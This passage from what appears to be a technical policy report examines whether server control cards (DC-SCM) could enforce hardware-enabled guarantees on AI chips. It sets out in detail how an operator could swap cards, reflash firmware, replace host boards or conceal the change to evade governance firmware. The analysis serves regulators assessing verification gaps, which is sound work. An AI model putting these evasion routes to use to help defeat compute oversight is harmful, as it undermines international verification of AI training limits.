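The host board could authenticate the card without any change to LTPI. Web browsers authenticate websites over network cables that do nothing to identify the website. Similarly, a chip on the host board could send a random number to the card over LTPI, and the card's root of trust could send back a signature and a certificate. LTPI would carry these messages as ordinary data, split over many frames.

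The I2C channel is the most natural route. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for this kind of exchange, can run over the MCTP message format, which can run over I2C. Lattice Semiconductor says it has verified MCTP on the I2C channel of its reference design. Either side can start an exchange on that channel, so the host board could issue a challenge at any time. The company's *Lattice OCP Ready Solutions for DC-SCM and HPM CPLD Connectivity* also lists a video on attesting devices over LTPI.

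The raw data channel would be faster but more awkward. In Lattice Semiconductor's version, the BMC starts every exchange, so the host board could only leave its random number in a register and wait for the card to read it. An uncontrolled card might never read it, so the host board would have to treat a missing response as a failure and not start the processors.

LTPI is fast enough for the card to send certificates and signatures during a server's startup without much delay. If these total 4,000 bytes, the data channel in the example above would need 8 to 12 milliseconds at four bytes per write. An I2C bus at 100 kHz would need at least 0.36 seconds, and more with the pauses that LTPI adds.

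This check has two limitations. Like any check by the host board, it must wait until the card has turned on the board's standby power. It also authenticates only the messages in the exchange itself, so the GPIO, UART and I2C traffic that follows has no protection beyond the checksum. A device on the wiring could pass the authentication messages through unchanged and then alter a reset signal or a sensor reading. Preventing that would require agreeing on a key during the exchange and using it to check later traffic cryptographically, which for the GPIOs would mean changing the LTPI frames.

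### What bypasses LTPI

Even a fully encrypted LTPI link would leave much of the connector unprotected. The presence contacts and the signals that control standby power need their own wires because they operate before the link exists. The faster buses also have their own wires. Nguyen and colleagues deal separately with PCIe and USB, which connect the BMC to the host as if the BMC were an expansion device, and with NC-SI, which lets the BMC share the host's network adapter. Some I2C buses and serial ports also cross the connector directly, even though LTPI can carry both.

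The QSPI bus and the JTAG port matter most when a card is swapped. A card could pass an identity check over LTPI and still supply altered UEFI firmware over QSPI, unless the check also covered the contents of the flash or the processor itself verified the code.

If a manufacturer put the check in the host board's CPLD and left the JTAG port open, an uncontrolled card might be able to erase the check before it ran.

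## Using the control card to enforce rules on AI chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the DC-SCM among several places to put a processor that checks what an AI chip is doing. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Petrie and Aarne discuss the card briefly and tentatively, and they are more enthusiastic about other hardware.

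### A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure

A country or company might agree to limit its AI training. Its rivals would want proof, but it would not want to show them its code and models. Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) to solve this problem, with two main parts. A *guarantee processor* monitors the AI chip, checks its work against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, so the details never leave the machine. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the hardware so that the owner cannot cut a wire or feed the processor false data.

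A companion overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, gives examples of possible rules, such as keeping a chip in an approved region or a training run below a set amount of computation. The chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules. The guarantee processor might also need a firmware update about every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived.

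If inspectors only want to verify past use, the enclosure only has to show visible damage after tampering. Visible damage would not deter a government that openly abandons a treaty. To hold that government to a promise about future use, the enclosure would have to sense the breach and disable the chip, for example by discharging a capacitor into it.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer to put the guarantee processor on the main data path, where everything entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through it. They call this an interlock. For existing servers, their leading candidate is the network interface controller (NIC), the adapter that connects a server's AI chips to other servers.

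### Why the control card is on the list

The control card's main attraction is that it could be deployed quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development. They wanted a system ready by 2027, which favors add-on parts for existing servers.

They give several reasons for choosing the control card. It would be fairly easy to replace with a dedicated flexHEG version, and it already receives data about the board, such as power use. It also matters less to the AI chips' performance than a NIC does, so engineers could change it with less disruption. Finally, it might be able to read the chips' memory.

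Their main reservation is that the card is off the main data path, which may make its readings easier for an attacker to falsify, or "spoof". The data in a training run moves between the AI chips, their memory and the NICs without passing through the card, which learns about this activity only from sensors and other chips' reports. An operator could attach a device to a sensor's wires to report low power use while the AI chip runs at full speed. An interlock is harder to fool because it handles the same data that the chip needs to work.

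Petrie and Aarne describe power use as hard to falsify without physical modifications. That helps against a hacker, but an operator willing to swap the control card can also rewire the power sensor.

Full flexHEG checking would require a much faster processor on the card as well as new firmware. Ideally, a guarantee processor could recheck the work of one computing unit on the AI chip. By the flexHEG proposal's count, an NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 192 of these units. The whole chip performs about 10 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, so one unit performs about 50 trillion. A BMC is built for reading sensors and is far slower.

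### Could the card read the AI chips' memory?

The DC-SCI connector includes a connection for the BMC over PCIe, the standard link for expansion devices. It also carries much more than PCIe, so Petrie and Aarne are imprecise when they write that the DC-SCM "is plugged in via PCIe". NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to read the memory of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, over PCIe, so using the control card to enforce rules on these chips is possible in principle.

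The connection is slow, however. Norton (2025), in *Case Study*, a set of NVIDIA slides, shows the layout of a compute tray in the GB200 and GB300 racks. The BMC appears to sit behind a third-generation PCIe switch on a single-lane link, while the main network adapters have 16 lanes each. A third-generation lane carries about 1 GB per second. According to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an industry analysis of NVIDIA's newer racks, a GB300 GPU has 288 GB of memory. Copying all of it would take

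288 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 288 seconds,

or almost five minutes, and the tray has four GPUs. The GPU itself reads and writes that memory at about 8,000 GB per second, so the contents would change throughout the copy unless the operator paused the job. Checking small samples would be more realistic. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which hardware stores hashes of occasional memory snapshots and an auditor later asks for the matching data. A slow link might be good enough for that.

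The route a read request takes from the card to a GPU is a bigger problem. The request has to pass through the switch and the tray's main processor, whose software the operator controls. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that a sophisticated actor might spoof reads that pass through several components. They add that NVIDIA's confidential computing feature, which shields a GPU's work from the rest of the machine, currently blocks such reads. An operator could therefore stop the card from reading the GPU by turning on a legitimate security feature.

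### NVIDIA's racks and the standard

The NVL72 is a rack in which 72 NVIDIA GPUs, spread over 18 compute trays, work closely together. Petrie and Aarne call it "mostly compatible" with the DC-SCM standard, saying that its card is slightly smaller but has the same electrical interfaces. They quote a post by NVIDIA (2024) that announces a DC-SCM design 10 percent smaller than the standard one but does not mention the electrical interfaces. The interfaces may well be the same, but confirming this would require comparing the pin assignments. Even if they match, a standard-size card might not fit.

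Lenovo's *Compute tray top view*, for its GB300 version of the rack, labels separate cards for the BMC, the TPM and a third controller, the HMC, but does not label any card as a DC-SCM. The Argus card, by contrast, carries both the BMC and the TPM. NVIDIA uses the name DC-SCM for a removable card in a different machine, the DGX B300.

The name DC-SCM also appears in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA presented in detail in January 2026. Chu and colleagues list a DC-SCM, a TPM and a system management module in its compute tray. These modules plug into a central board through a connector NVIDIA specifies and must follow NVIDIA's dimensions, so a card made for an ordinary DC-SCM slot would probably not fit. NVIDIA plans to contribute the tray design to the Open Compute Project, which would make it easier for other companies to build a matching card.

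Chu and colleagues also report that the largest cloud companies usually design their own management modules, which are among the few parts of the tray that NVIDIA lets customers change. This makes governance harder because some of the operators that a government would most want to oversee already design their own control cards, so a rule would have to cover several private designs. Some customers are considering merging the management modules into the tray's power module, which would leave no separate control card to replace.

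### The second management controller

Petrie and Aarne, when discussing retrofits, treat "Hardware Management Controller" as another name for the BMC. But on NVIDIA's GB200 trays, the BMC and the HMC are different devices. In an NVIDIA user guide (2025), HMC stands for Host Management Controller, and the device has its own firmware, event log and root of trust. The guide's commands refer to the HMC as the manager of the "HGX baseboard", NVIDIA's usual term for the board that holds the GPUs.

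An administrator can use the BMC to restart the HMC or update firmware on the GPU side. But replacing the BMC's card leaves the HMC and its firmware in place. A governance card would rely on the HMC for much of its information about the GPUs, and could probably change their settings only in ways the HMC allows.

The table lists the main functions of a governance card on such a tray. NVIDIA does not publish the full path of every reading, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

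| Type | Function | Needs the HMC? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the tray's total power, temperatures and fan speeds | Probably not |
| Observe | Read each GPU's power use and firmware version | Probably |
| Observe | Sample GPU memory over PCIe | No, but unproven |
| Report | Sign records and send them from the card's network port | No |
| Block | Keep the host off or cut its power | No |
| Block | Lower a GPU's power limit | Probably |
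| Block | Refuse a firmware update for the GPU board | Possibly |

### Observing, reporting and blocking

Power use is the most useful data the card can observe today. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the company's power management software already reads power use and sets limits for individual GPUs through the BMC's Redfish interface, a standard way to manage servers over a network. A long training run draws high power for days or weeks, so a record of power use would show roughly how heavily a server had been used.

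Power use alone would not reveal what the server had worked on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Classifiers have identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but they also used data on network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic, and nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to disguise the work. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The operator can also legitimately change the server's power use. Chu and colleagues describe default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, and customers may choose others.

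Reporting is easier because the card has its own network port and a root of trust that can sign records. The operator could not alter a signed report without detection, but could delay or drop it, because in NVIDIA's design the port connects to the rack's management network, which the operator runs. The outside party could treat a missing report as a violation, but some reports will be missing because a card is broken.

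The card controls the host board's power, so it could keep a server from starting without a valid license, or shut it down when the license expires. It could also lower the GPUs' power limits to slow them. But it has no access to instructions or training data, so it can't stop a forbidden job while allowing a permitted one on the same server. At best, it could shut down or slow a server after someone had detected a violation by other means.

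The operator also needs the BMC for ordinary work. NVIDIA's guide gives the administrator commands to install firmware, turn off write protection and reset the BMC to its factory settings. A governance card would have to restrict some of these commands while still letting technicians repair the server. The operator could also manage the GPUs through `nvidia-smi`, a program on the main processors that Lenovo's *Management options* lists for monitoring and managing them.

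### Easy to fit, easy to remove

NVIDIA's *DC-SCM Module Replacement* describes how to change the card in a DGX B300. The technician turns off the power, pulls out the motherboard tray, removes a network bay, releases a latch and slides the old card out. The technician then installs the new card the same way, updates the firmware and runs a health check. The instructions include no step for pairing the card with the server or getting permission to use it. This makes it easier to add a governance card, but also easier for an operator to remove one.

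Some machines take longer. On one of Lenovo's water-cooled trays, the technician must first remove the water loop and the host board, but this slows installing and removing the card equally. As a rough illustration, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with four to a tray has 25,000 control cards. If each change takes an hour, changing all of them takes 25,000 hours, or about a dozen people working for a year. A government could probably afford that labor to install the cards, and the owner of a cluster worth billions of dollars could afford it to remove them. The owner might not need to change them all.

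Petrie and Aarne recognize that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from the AI chip, and suggest a retrofitted enclosure as a defense. An enclosure around the card alone would not help, because the operator can unplug the card without opening it. Its sensors might then erase its keys or destroy it, but the GPUs would be unharmed. The three-month update rule also fails, because a card that has been removed from the server can't block anything.

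Either the enclosure would have to surround the whole tray, or the GPUs or host board would have to be built to run only with the right card. Sealing the tray gives up much of the convenience that made the card attractive. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that stays closed permanently, but AI hardware fails often. They cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Spare GPUs inside each enclosure would reduce the need to open it but would add cost. Tamper-evident seals would allow repairs, but an inspector would have to replace them after each repair.

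Petrie and Aarne's preferred NIC is also removable, but in their design it encrypts the traffic between servers and shares keys only with approved devices. An operator who fitted an ordinary NIC in one server would cut that server off from the governed ones, and would have to replace the NIC in every server meant to work with it. The control card has no similar protection. A server with an uncontrolled card could join the same training run as its neighbors, because the training traffic never passes through the card.

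Researchers have recognized the general problem. Petrie and colleagues call it "very difficult" to ensure that nobody could swap out a flexHEG chip in a military system during a conflict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to physical attack by well-resourced opponents, possibly including governments, as an open challenge.

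### The law and the 2026 taxonomy

No law, export rule or procurement standard appears to have required governance firmware on control cards by December 2026. The evidence is strongest up to April 2026, when Ansari reviewed the main rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. A 2023 US order required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. All three approaches relied on developers to report their own computing figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

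US export controls restrict who may buy advanced AI chips. Ansari points out that these controls assume someone can verify how buyers use the chips after the sale, but provide no way to do it. An operator who fits an ordinary control card today therefore seems to break no verification rule, and "uncontrolled" describes a card that would violate a future law, contract or treaty.

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to use. It has no category for the control card or any other board-level management controller. FlexHEG appears under on-chip metering and again under verifiable claims. Ansari rates both as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. (Petrie and Aarne do mention an early flexHEG prototype, which measures power.)

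Those ratings do not apply directly to a governance card. Ansari describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A control card does not sit in that position and has no such enclosure. The card's individual functions are more mature. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable now, and BMCs already switch servers off every day. A way to make the server depend on one particular card still has to be developed.

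## Could an operator fit a card without governance firmware?

An operator who wants to be rid of governance firmware needs a server that still does useful work and an outside party that doesn't object. This comes down to six premises, which must all hold for the same server at the same time:

1. *Supply.* The operator can obtain a working card that lacks the governance firmware.
2. *Connection.* The card fits the slot, and its signals and LTPI link work with the host board.
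3. *Startup.* The host board turns on with this card in place.
4. *Boot firmware.* The processors accept the UEFI firmware that the card supplies.
5. *AI chips.* The AI chips remain usable at close to their normal speed.
6. *Concealment.* Nobody who could impose a penalty notices the change.

A regulator needs only one premise to fail reliably, so it is tempting to give each a probability and multiply. At 80 percent each, the operator's chance would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. But that calculation suits an attacker who gets one attempt. The operator owns the server, can try a card on one machine behind a closed door, and can keep fixing faults until it works. A premise that is merely difficult will delay this operator. To stop them, a component or person outside their control has to make the premise false. (Concealment is different, because an operator who gets caught can't simply try again.)

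### Getting a card

The easiest premise to defend is that replacement cards are available to buy. In March 2024, Axiado (2024) listed four versions of its card as available, one with a 10-gigabit network port. Flex sells two models and will add or remove components to suit a buyer. AIC, a server maker, offers a revision 2.1 card with a newer BMC chip, the ASPEED AST2700, and an optional root of trust.

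No law yet requires governance firmware, so if a rule took effect tomorrow, ordinary cards like these would all be uncontrolled. A government could restrict sales from then on, but it would still have to deal with the cards already in service and with new ones for servers the rule didn't cover. The standard would not help much because, according to the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management* page, the connector pin-out specifies the module, so a card can fit the standard whatever its firmware does on behalf of a third party.

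Few companies make specialized BMC chips, but restricting them wouldn't cover every card, because a DC-SCM can be built without one. Antmicro, an engineering company, released an open-hardware DC-SCM 2.1 card in October 2025 whose main processor is the NXP i.MX943, a general-purpose chip. A Lattice FPGA beside it collects sensor readings, adapts the card's signals to the server and acts as the root of trust. Both chips sit on a module that Antmicro also recommends for robots and drones, so a ban on these parts would affect many unrelated products.

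The module goes onto a larger board with the DC-SCI connector, a network port, a video output and a slot for a UEFI flash chip. The card runs OpenBMC. Anyone may manufacture the boards from Antmicro's files, with or without changes. An operator would still have to get the boards made, install the firmware and find the faults. This is routine work for a large cloud provider but a serious project for a small company.

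### What Antmicro demonstrated

Antmicro showed the card at the Open Compute Project's global summit that month. The host board was Intel's Lincoln City, which Antmicro (2026) describes as compliant with the Open Compute Project's standards. OpenBMC on the card read the temperature sensors at the processor's air inlet and outlet, controlled the chassis fans, and displayed the temperatures on a web page. The boards exchanged the readings and fan commands over I2C buses carried by LTPI.

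This is good evidence for the connection premise, because a card built from a published design fitted a server's host board, completed link setup and did some useful work. But Antmicro customized the logic on both sides, modifying Lattice's LTPI design to make one version for the card's FPGA and another for the host board's. An operator with an ordinary server would start with host-board logic that another company wrote, and would have to make the card match that logic or find a way to change the logic.

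The demonstration was also narrow. It tunneled only I2C and GPIO signals, and Antmicro reports only fan control and temperature reading. Starting the processors with UEFI firmware from the card would have been a much stronger result. Antmicro says the standard allows this and the card has the slot for it, but does not describe testing it on Lincoln City. Antmicro also does not mention any AI chips in the server.

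The link logic is freely available and small enough to fit on an inexpensive FPGA. Each end of the link takes roughly 2,400 to 3,300 lookup tables, the small building blocks of an FPGA, in the Lattice design that Antmicro lists as version 1.4.3. That must be Lattice's own numbering, since the standard's LTPI revisions run only from 1.0 to 1.2.

A newer, undated page, Antmicro's *Scalable, secure and customizable DC‑SCM solutions for server management*, goes further and advertises complete, booted servers that use the company's open cards and OpenBMC. Antmicro lists a debugging board as part of that work. The board sits between the card and the host board and can supply its own signals and boot firmware, so it is unclear whether a card has started an unmodified server without help. Still, Antmicro sells this work as a service, so it has probably done much more than get fans spinning.

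### Why cards are not freely interchangeable

The best reason to doubt that an operator could swap cards is that engineers who work with them find it hard even when everyone cooperates. The cards are much less interchangeable than the word "standard" suggests.

The connector is one obstacle to fitting a different card, because the *DC-SCI Pin Definition* permits several functions on many contacts. For example, one pair can carry a PCIe lane, the clock of a second LTPI link or part of a video signal. The Argus card leaves that pair unconnected, so a host board that relied on it would lose that function. The route to the TPM also varies, with some hosts using a dedicated bus and others using the bus that carries the UEFI firmware. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "a more universal" card could include logic to switch between the two.

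Firmware is another obstacle, because a BMC has to know which sensor is on which bus and which signal resets which component. OpenBMC's source tree therefore has separate builds for a long list of named machines. Antmicro writes that BMCs have historically needed custom software for every new server platform. An Argus card that doesn't recognize its host board falls back to the minimal mode described earlier, and an operator would not run an AI cluster in that mode.

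The programmable logic on the host board also matters, because it routes each signal after it leaves the LTPI link. Two makers can both follow the link protocol and still assign "power fault" and "fan failure" to different positions, so compliance doesn't guarantee compatibility. In 2023 slides on the wider family of modular server standards, the Open Compute Project notes that a host board with fewer connectors than recommended still complies but "may not work in a different application".

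The way companies sell cards also supports the objection. AIC supplies its card with its own Jupiter motherboard. Antmicro reports many inquiries about its card, often from customers who want to adapt it to a custom server. Customers usually wouldn't pay for adaptation if the card worked when they plugged it in.

Some manufacturers are more optimistic. Kondapalli and colleagues write that Axiado's card needs only a host board that complies with the specification, and Lattice Semiconductor advertises "proven interoperability with major server vendors" for its link logic. Both claims come from companies that sell these products. Flex (2025) makes a narrower, more believable claim that its 2.1 card supports modular host boards that follow the Open Compute Project's designs and other servers with a matching "Type 1" pin-out.

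So an operator who buys a card at random and pushes it into an AI server will probably be disappointed. But the objection doesn't carry over to an operator who is prepared to do some engineering. That operator already has a card that works, namely the governed one, and can compare any substitute with it. The adaptation also has to be done only once for each server model. Suppose it takes five engineers a year, at $300,000 each. For the cluster of 25,000 control cards described earlier, the cost per card is

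$1,500,000 ÷ 25,000 = $60.

Even if this guess is too low by a factor of ten, the work would cost a tiny fraction of the price of the AI chips. Incompatibility protects much better against an operator with a few dozen servers, who would have to spread the same cost over far fewer cards. It also delays the substitution and forces the operator to involve more people, any of whom might disclose it.

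### The Open Boot and Management Framework

The industry regards this incompatibility as a defect and is trying to remove it. The Open Compute Project's *Modular Hardware System* group names interoperability as its goal. Antmicro's newest card, designed with the chip maker Altera, follows the "HPM Common Circuits Type 1" specification, which was still in development in 2023. The firmware company AMI advertises plug-and-play software that detects and configures the parts of a modular server in *Partnership Forum for Open Compute + 2026 OCP EMEA Summit* (2026).

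The most ambitious effort is the Open Boot and Management Framework (OBMF). A card now has to handle several boot and management interfaces, which vary with the maker of the host's processor. OBMF would replace them with one set of messages between the BMC and the processor, covering boot, configuration and normal operation. DMTF's *OBMF over MCTP Binding Specification* (2026) describes how to carry these messages over MCTP, the format that already runs over I2C, PCIe and USB. A card that handled OBMF could manage an Intel, AMD or Arm host in much the same way.

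The Open Compute Project's charter for this work requires the protocol to be independent of the processor's vendor and reusable in devices other than the control card. The effort's leaders titled a 2025 talk about it "on the mission for Universal- Vendor Agnostic DC-SCM", and a 2026 talk covered managing AI platforms.

If OBMF succeeds, it will remove much of the firmware obstacle and some of the wiring obstacle for third-party cards. It won't make them all interchangeable, because the charter allows vendor-specific extensions, and a card will still need the right shape and power connections. It also won't give the BMC complete information about a particular server's fans and sensors.

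OBMF could also help a regulator, because a common protocol would give a processor or host board a standard channel for requesting proof of the card's identity. The charter calls for alignment with existing security standards such as SPDM, but it puts new security protocols out of scope and does not require a host to refuse an unknown card. Since OBMF would remove an accidental barrier to substitution, someone else would have to add a deliberate safeguard.

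None of this will affect servers very soon. In June 2026, the latest version of the core specification was still 0.7.1, from October 2025. A companion specification for USB had reached version 1.0, but DMTF's draft of March 2026 had no assigned message number and its overview was still marked "TBD". Contributors from Intel, Lenovo and Microsoft worked on that draft, so the effort has serious backing. The existing incompatibilities will remain in AI servers already in operation.

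### Starting the host and its processors

Once a card works electrically with the host board, little else in the published startup sequence would stop it. As described earlier, the Argus and Tahoe cards examine the host board, which checks at most that a card is present. The startup premise therefore holds unless the server's maker has added a test. Some makers bind a card to a host board, and a substitute could fail that check.

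The boot firmware premise depends on the processor. Some processors hold a boot key in fuses and won't run UEFI firmware without a matching signature. An operator can't forge that signature but doesn't need to, because the governance firmware runs on the BMC and can be removed without changing the UEFI firmware. If the substitute card carries the server maker's own signed UEFI firmware, it passes the processor's check. A fused key would help only if the signed UEFI firmware stopped the boot when the governed card was missing, or if the processor sent evidence about the card to another party.

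An operator who prefers different boot firmware could start with coreboot, an open-source project. On servers whose processors check firmware signatures, the operator would also need the holder of the signing key to sign it. Open-source firmware can work with these checks, since Intel lists measured boot, TPM support and its own startup protections among coreboot's features.

### Keeping the AI chips usable

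A server can boot and still be unable to run AI workloads. AI chips draw a lot of power and need constant cooling, and the card helps manage both. In a document on managing accelerators, the Open Compute Project complains that different vendors' products have "a wide variety of management interfaces with little commonality". A third-party card might therefore start the processors but fail to read the AI chips' temperatures or run the cooling correctly. The chips would then slow down or switch off to prevent damage.

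Two features of current designs make this easier to solve. First, many accelerator boards have their own management controller, as NVIDIA's GB200 trays do. DMTF has published guidance on how a server can use Redfish to combine the management data from such a board with its own. A substitute card would then need to communicate with one controller on the accelerator board and would not have to handle the details of each chip. Second, the AI chips' work does not pass through the card, so a slow or crude BMC would not slow training as long as power and cooling were adequate.

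There is less evidence on this question than on supply or connection. Antmicro's fan demonstration is relevant because a substitute card must control cooling, but cooling one processor board is much easier than cooling a rack of GPUs. There seems to be no public test of a third-party card in a modern AI server running a training job. A genuine replacement card for the same server avoids this problem because its maker designed it for that server's AI chips.

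### Going unnoticed

If governance firmware sends regular reports, removing it leaves a gap in the reports that the operator has to explain, perhaps by claiming a fault. If it only stores records until an inspector visits, the operator has much longer before it has to explain the missing records.

The server's own alarms may not reveal a card swap made while the server is off. Argus supports an optional switch that detects when someone opens the chassis, which a technician must do to release the card's internal lock. The switch has battery backup, so it works even when the server has no power. But its signal goes to the card, which stores the event. The BMC can't report the event until power returns, and by then a different card may be in the slot. The designers wanted to warn the operator about intruders, and the card is a sensible place to keep the record for that purpose.

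An inspector can reliably detect a concealed card swap only with evidence from hardware that stays in the server when the card is removed (the host board, the processors and the AI chips) or from the inspector's own records, kept outside the building.

### Five ways to escape the governance firmware

Buying another company's card is probably not the most practical way to get an ungoverned server. The table compares it with four other ways. "Met" means the hardware already satisfies the premise, and "open" means the operator still has to make it true.

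| Case | Supply | Connection | Startup | Boot firmware | AI chips | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party card | Met | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Genuine card from an ungoverned server | Open | Met | Open | Usually met | Met | Open |
| Original card with other firmware | Open | Met | Usually met | Usually met | Open | Open |
| Governed card in place but not in control | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly met |
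| Replaced host board | Open | Met | Usually met | Open | Open | Open |

**A third-party card** faces every engineering problem described above. It is also the easiest substitute to recognize, because its maker, certificates and firmware all differ from those of the original. A host board or inspector with any list of approved cards would reject it.

**A genuine card from an ungoverned server** of the same model avoids nearly all the compatibility work. The interoperability objection does not apply, since the maker built the card for that server. The operator might get such cards from older stock, spare parts, or servers in a country without the rule. The card passes an authenticity test, so the checker would have to know which individual card belongs in the server, or which firmware it should be running, to catch it. This case is more worrying for a regulator than the third-party card, and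 a rule that only required "genuine parts" would miss it.

**The original card with other firmware** needs no new hardware, so the supply premise here means that the operator has firmware that manages the server properly and that the card's root of trust will accept. The write-once keys on an Argus card give an outsider some real protection, as long as the operator doesn't control the signing keys. The protection is weaker if the card will also accept an older, properly signed version without the governance functions. Because the card is the same, recording its serial number or identity key doesn't reveal the new firmware. The checker needs fresh, signed evidence of which firmware the card is running.

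**A governed card left in place but not in control** is the hardest case to build and potentially the hardest to detect. The genuine card stays powered, runs the approved firmware and answers challenges correctly, while another controller runs the server. The operator needs custom hardware and has to feed the governed card believable readings. The card's identity and firmware would pass inspection, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show whether that card powers and boots this particular server.

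A milder version needs no extra hardware. The card keeps doing its normal job, but the operator changes the AI chips' settings through software on the main processors. If the governance firmware was supposed to limit those settings, it no longer can, even though the card is present and uncompromised.

**Replacing the host board** is another option. If the governed server's board accepts only a particular card, the operator can move the valuable parts to a board without that restriction. The new board and its card can come as a matching pair, so the card will connect and the server will usually start. Replacing the old host board also removes any check it performed. The operator must obtain a board that accepts the same AI chips, which is much harder than finding a control card, and the processors may still enforce their own boot keys. A binding record stored only on the host board and the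 card would not reveal the exchange. Honest repairs will also produce new pairs, because HPE requires a new card whenever someone replaces the host board in its modular servers.

These cases require different evidence. A list of approved card models would detect only the crudest of the five substitutes. A record of individual cards would detect most swapped cards but not changed firmware, and firmware attestation would not show which machine the card controls. If a regulator blocks only one of these methods, a capable operator would probably consider the others.

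### Three kinds of operator

**On a standard server**, where the host board requires only that the card be compatible, the operator could probably fit an uncontrolled card. A genuine card of the same model should work with little effort. A third-party card is likely to need adaptation. It is reasonable to infer that it could then run an AI server at full speed, but nobody has publicly tested this. The main uncertainty is whether the operator could conceal the swap, though nothing in the published card designs would make the host board report it.

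**A maker's locked server** is harder to fit with a substitute card. A binding scheme could stop the substitute at startup, and fused boot keys could restrict the UEFI firmware it supplies. A third-party card would quite likely fail, and even a genuine card might need the maker's permission to work. But the maker has to allow some replacements, because cards and host boards break. If the operator's own administrators can approve a new pair, the lock mainly protects against thieves and counterfeiters. It serves a regulator only if approval depends on the governance firmware and someone other than the operator grants it. Locks vary by product, so a brochure that calls a server "secure" isn't enough to show whether its operator could fit a substitute.

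**An operator that designs its own boards** could almost certainly fit a card without governance firmware. It decides what the host board checks, writes the logic on both sides of the link and may hold the keys that sign the firmware. Because it makes its own cards, they don't need to be compatible with anyone else's. Electronic Design lists Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft as adopters of the standard, and some of these companies have long experience with low-level firmware. The coreboot project reports that Meta, Intel and partners developed open boot firmware for a server called Delta Lake, which reached production quality for some uses in July 2021.

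Such a company may not want to cheat, and thousands of its employees would have to keep quiet if it did, but its own card and host board can't give an outsider independent evidence that it hasn't cheated. That evidence would have to come from chips that another company makes and locks, or from inspectors who don't rely on what the server reports about itself.

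## How the host board could check its card

HPE publishes an unusually detailed account of how it ties a control card to a particular host board. The scheme is similar to the protection a regulator would want, except that it checks the host board instead of the card and can be reset by the operator.

### HPE's binding scheme

On HPE's modular servers, the control card includes HPE's BMC, called Integrated Lights-Out (iLO). To bind a card to a host board, an administrator sends iLO a Redfish command called `RebindHPM`. The administrator's account must have an extra privilege called Recovery Set, and a security jumper must be disabled. The administrator then confirms that the host board's verification status is "Success" and switches the server's power off and on.

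After that, iLO verifies the host board at every boot. If verification fails, iLO logs the failure and a policy setting determines how the server boots, according to HPE's iLO 7 user guide (2025). HPE says binding is meant to detect unauthorized replacement of the host board.

HPE's check is useful to an owner worried about tampering in transit, but it does little to restrain an owner who wants to replace the card, because the verifier is on the card. Another company would have no reason to include HPE's check on its own card, and HPE describes no corresponding check of the card by the host board.

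A genuine HPE card from an ungoverned server would run the check and probably fail to recognize the host board. The operator could then rebind the card to the board. In a support notice about replacing these parts, HPE tells customers that the iLO credentials are on a tag attached to the card, so whoever has the card can usually authorize the rebinding. The jumper may stop a remote intruder with a stolen password, but the operator can open the server and change the jumper setting.

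HPE's repair rules also allow exceptions to its requirement that every new host board get a new card. The support notice, updated in July 2025, lets the technician keep the existing card unless it is an iLO 6 model and nobody can find its credentials. If the credentials are missing on the day of the repair, HPE's engineer installs the hardware anyway and leaves instructions for binding it later. An HPE service guide also includes a procedure for re-entering the server's serial number, so an inspector cannot rely on the number iLO reports as proof of which host board is present.

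An outside party might be able to detect a card replacement from the delay it causes. HPE (2025) warns that the first boot after replacing the card or the host board can take about 30 minutes while the two synchronize. A delay that long would leave a visible gap in the server's regular reports, but a legitimate repair would leave the same gap.

### Dell and Lenovo

Dell's current servers have their management controller on a DC-SCM, according to ITPro's *Dell iDRAC10 review*. Dell's video *How to Replace DC-SCM and Attic Board in a PowerEdge R770* (2024) shows the mechanical steps for replacing the card, but it is weak evidence about whether the firmware then pairs the new card with the host board.

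Dell binds a smaller part, the plug-in TPM module, very strictly. For a server built from removable sleds, Dell warns that installing the module cryptographically binds it to that system board. Removing the module breaks the binding, and nobody can then reinstall it on that board or any other. If control cards worked this way, an operator could not make what is probably the easiest substitution, moving a card from an ungoverned server to a governed one. But the operator could still install an unused card without governance firmware, and technicians would ruin a good card every time they removed one.

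Lenovo mainly restricts who may replace the board. *System I/O board replacement (trained technicians only)* reserves the job for technicians Lenovo has certified, and Lenovo reserves the UEFI firmware update that follows for its own service technicians. These rules prevent accidents, but they don't stop owners from opening their servers.

Lenovo's SR665 V3 server has its root of trust on a separate module, and the *ThinkSystem SR665 V3 User Guide* tells the technician to move that module from the old card to the new one. The root of trust therefore stays with the server through an ordinary card replacement, which would help anyone who tracks its identity. An operator could still fit a different module, although Lenovo warns technicians to check the processor's fuse policy when replacing the module and the processor board together.

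### The SPDM exchange

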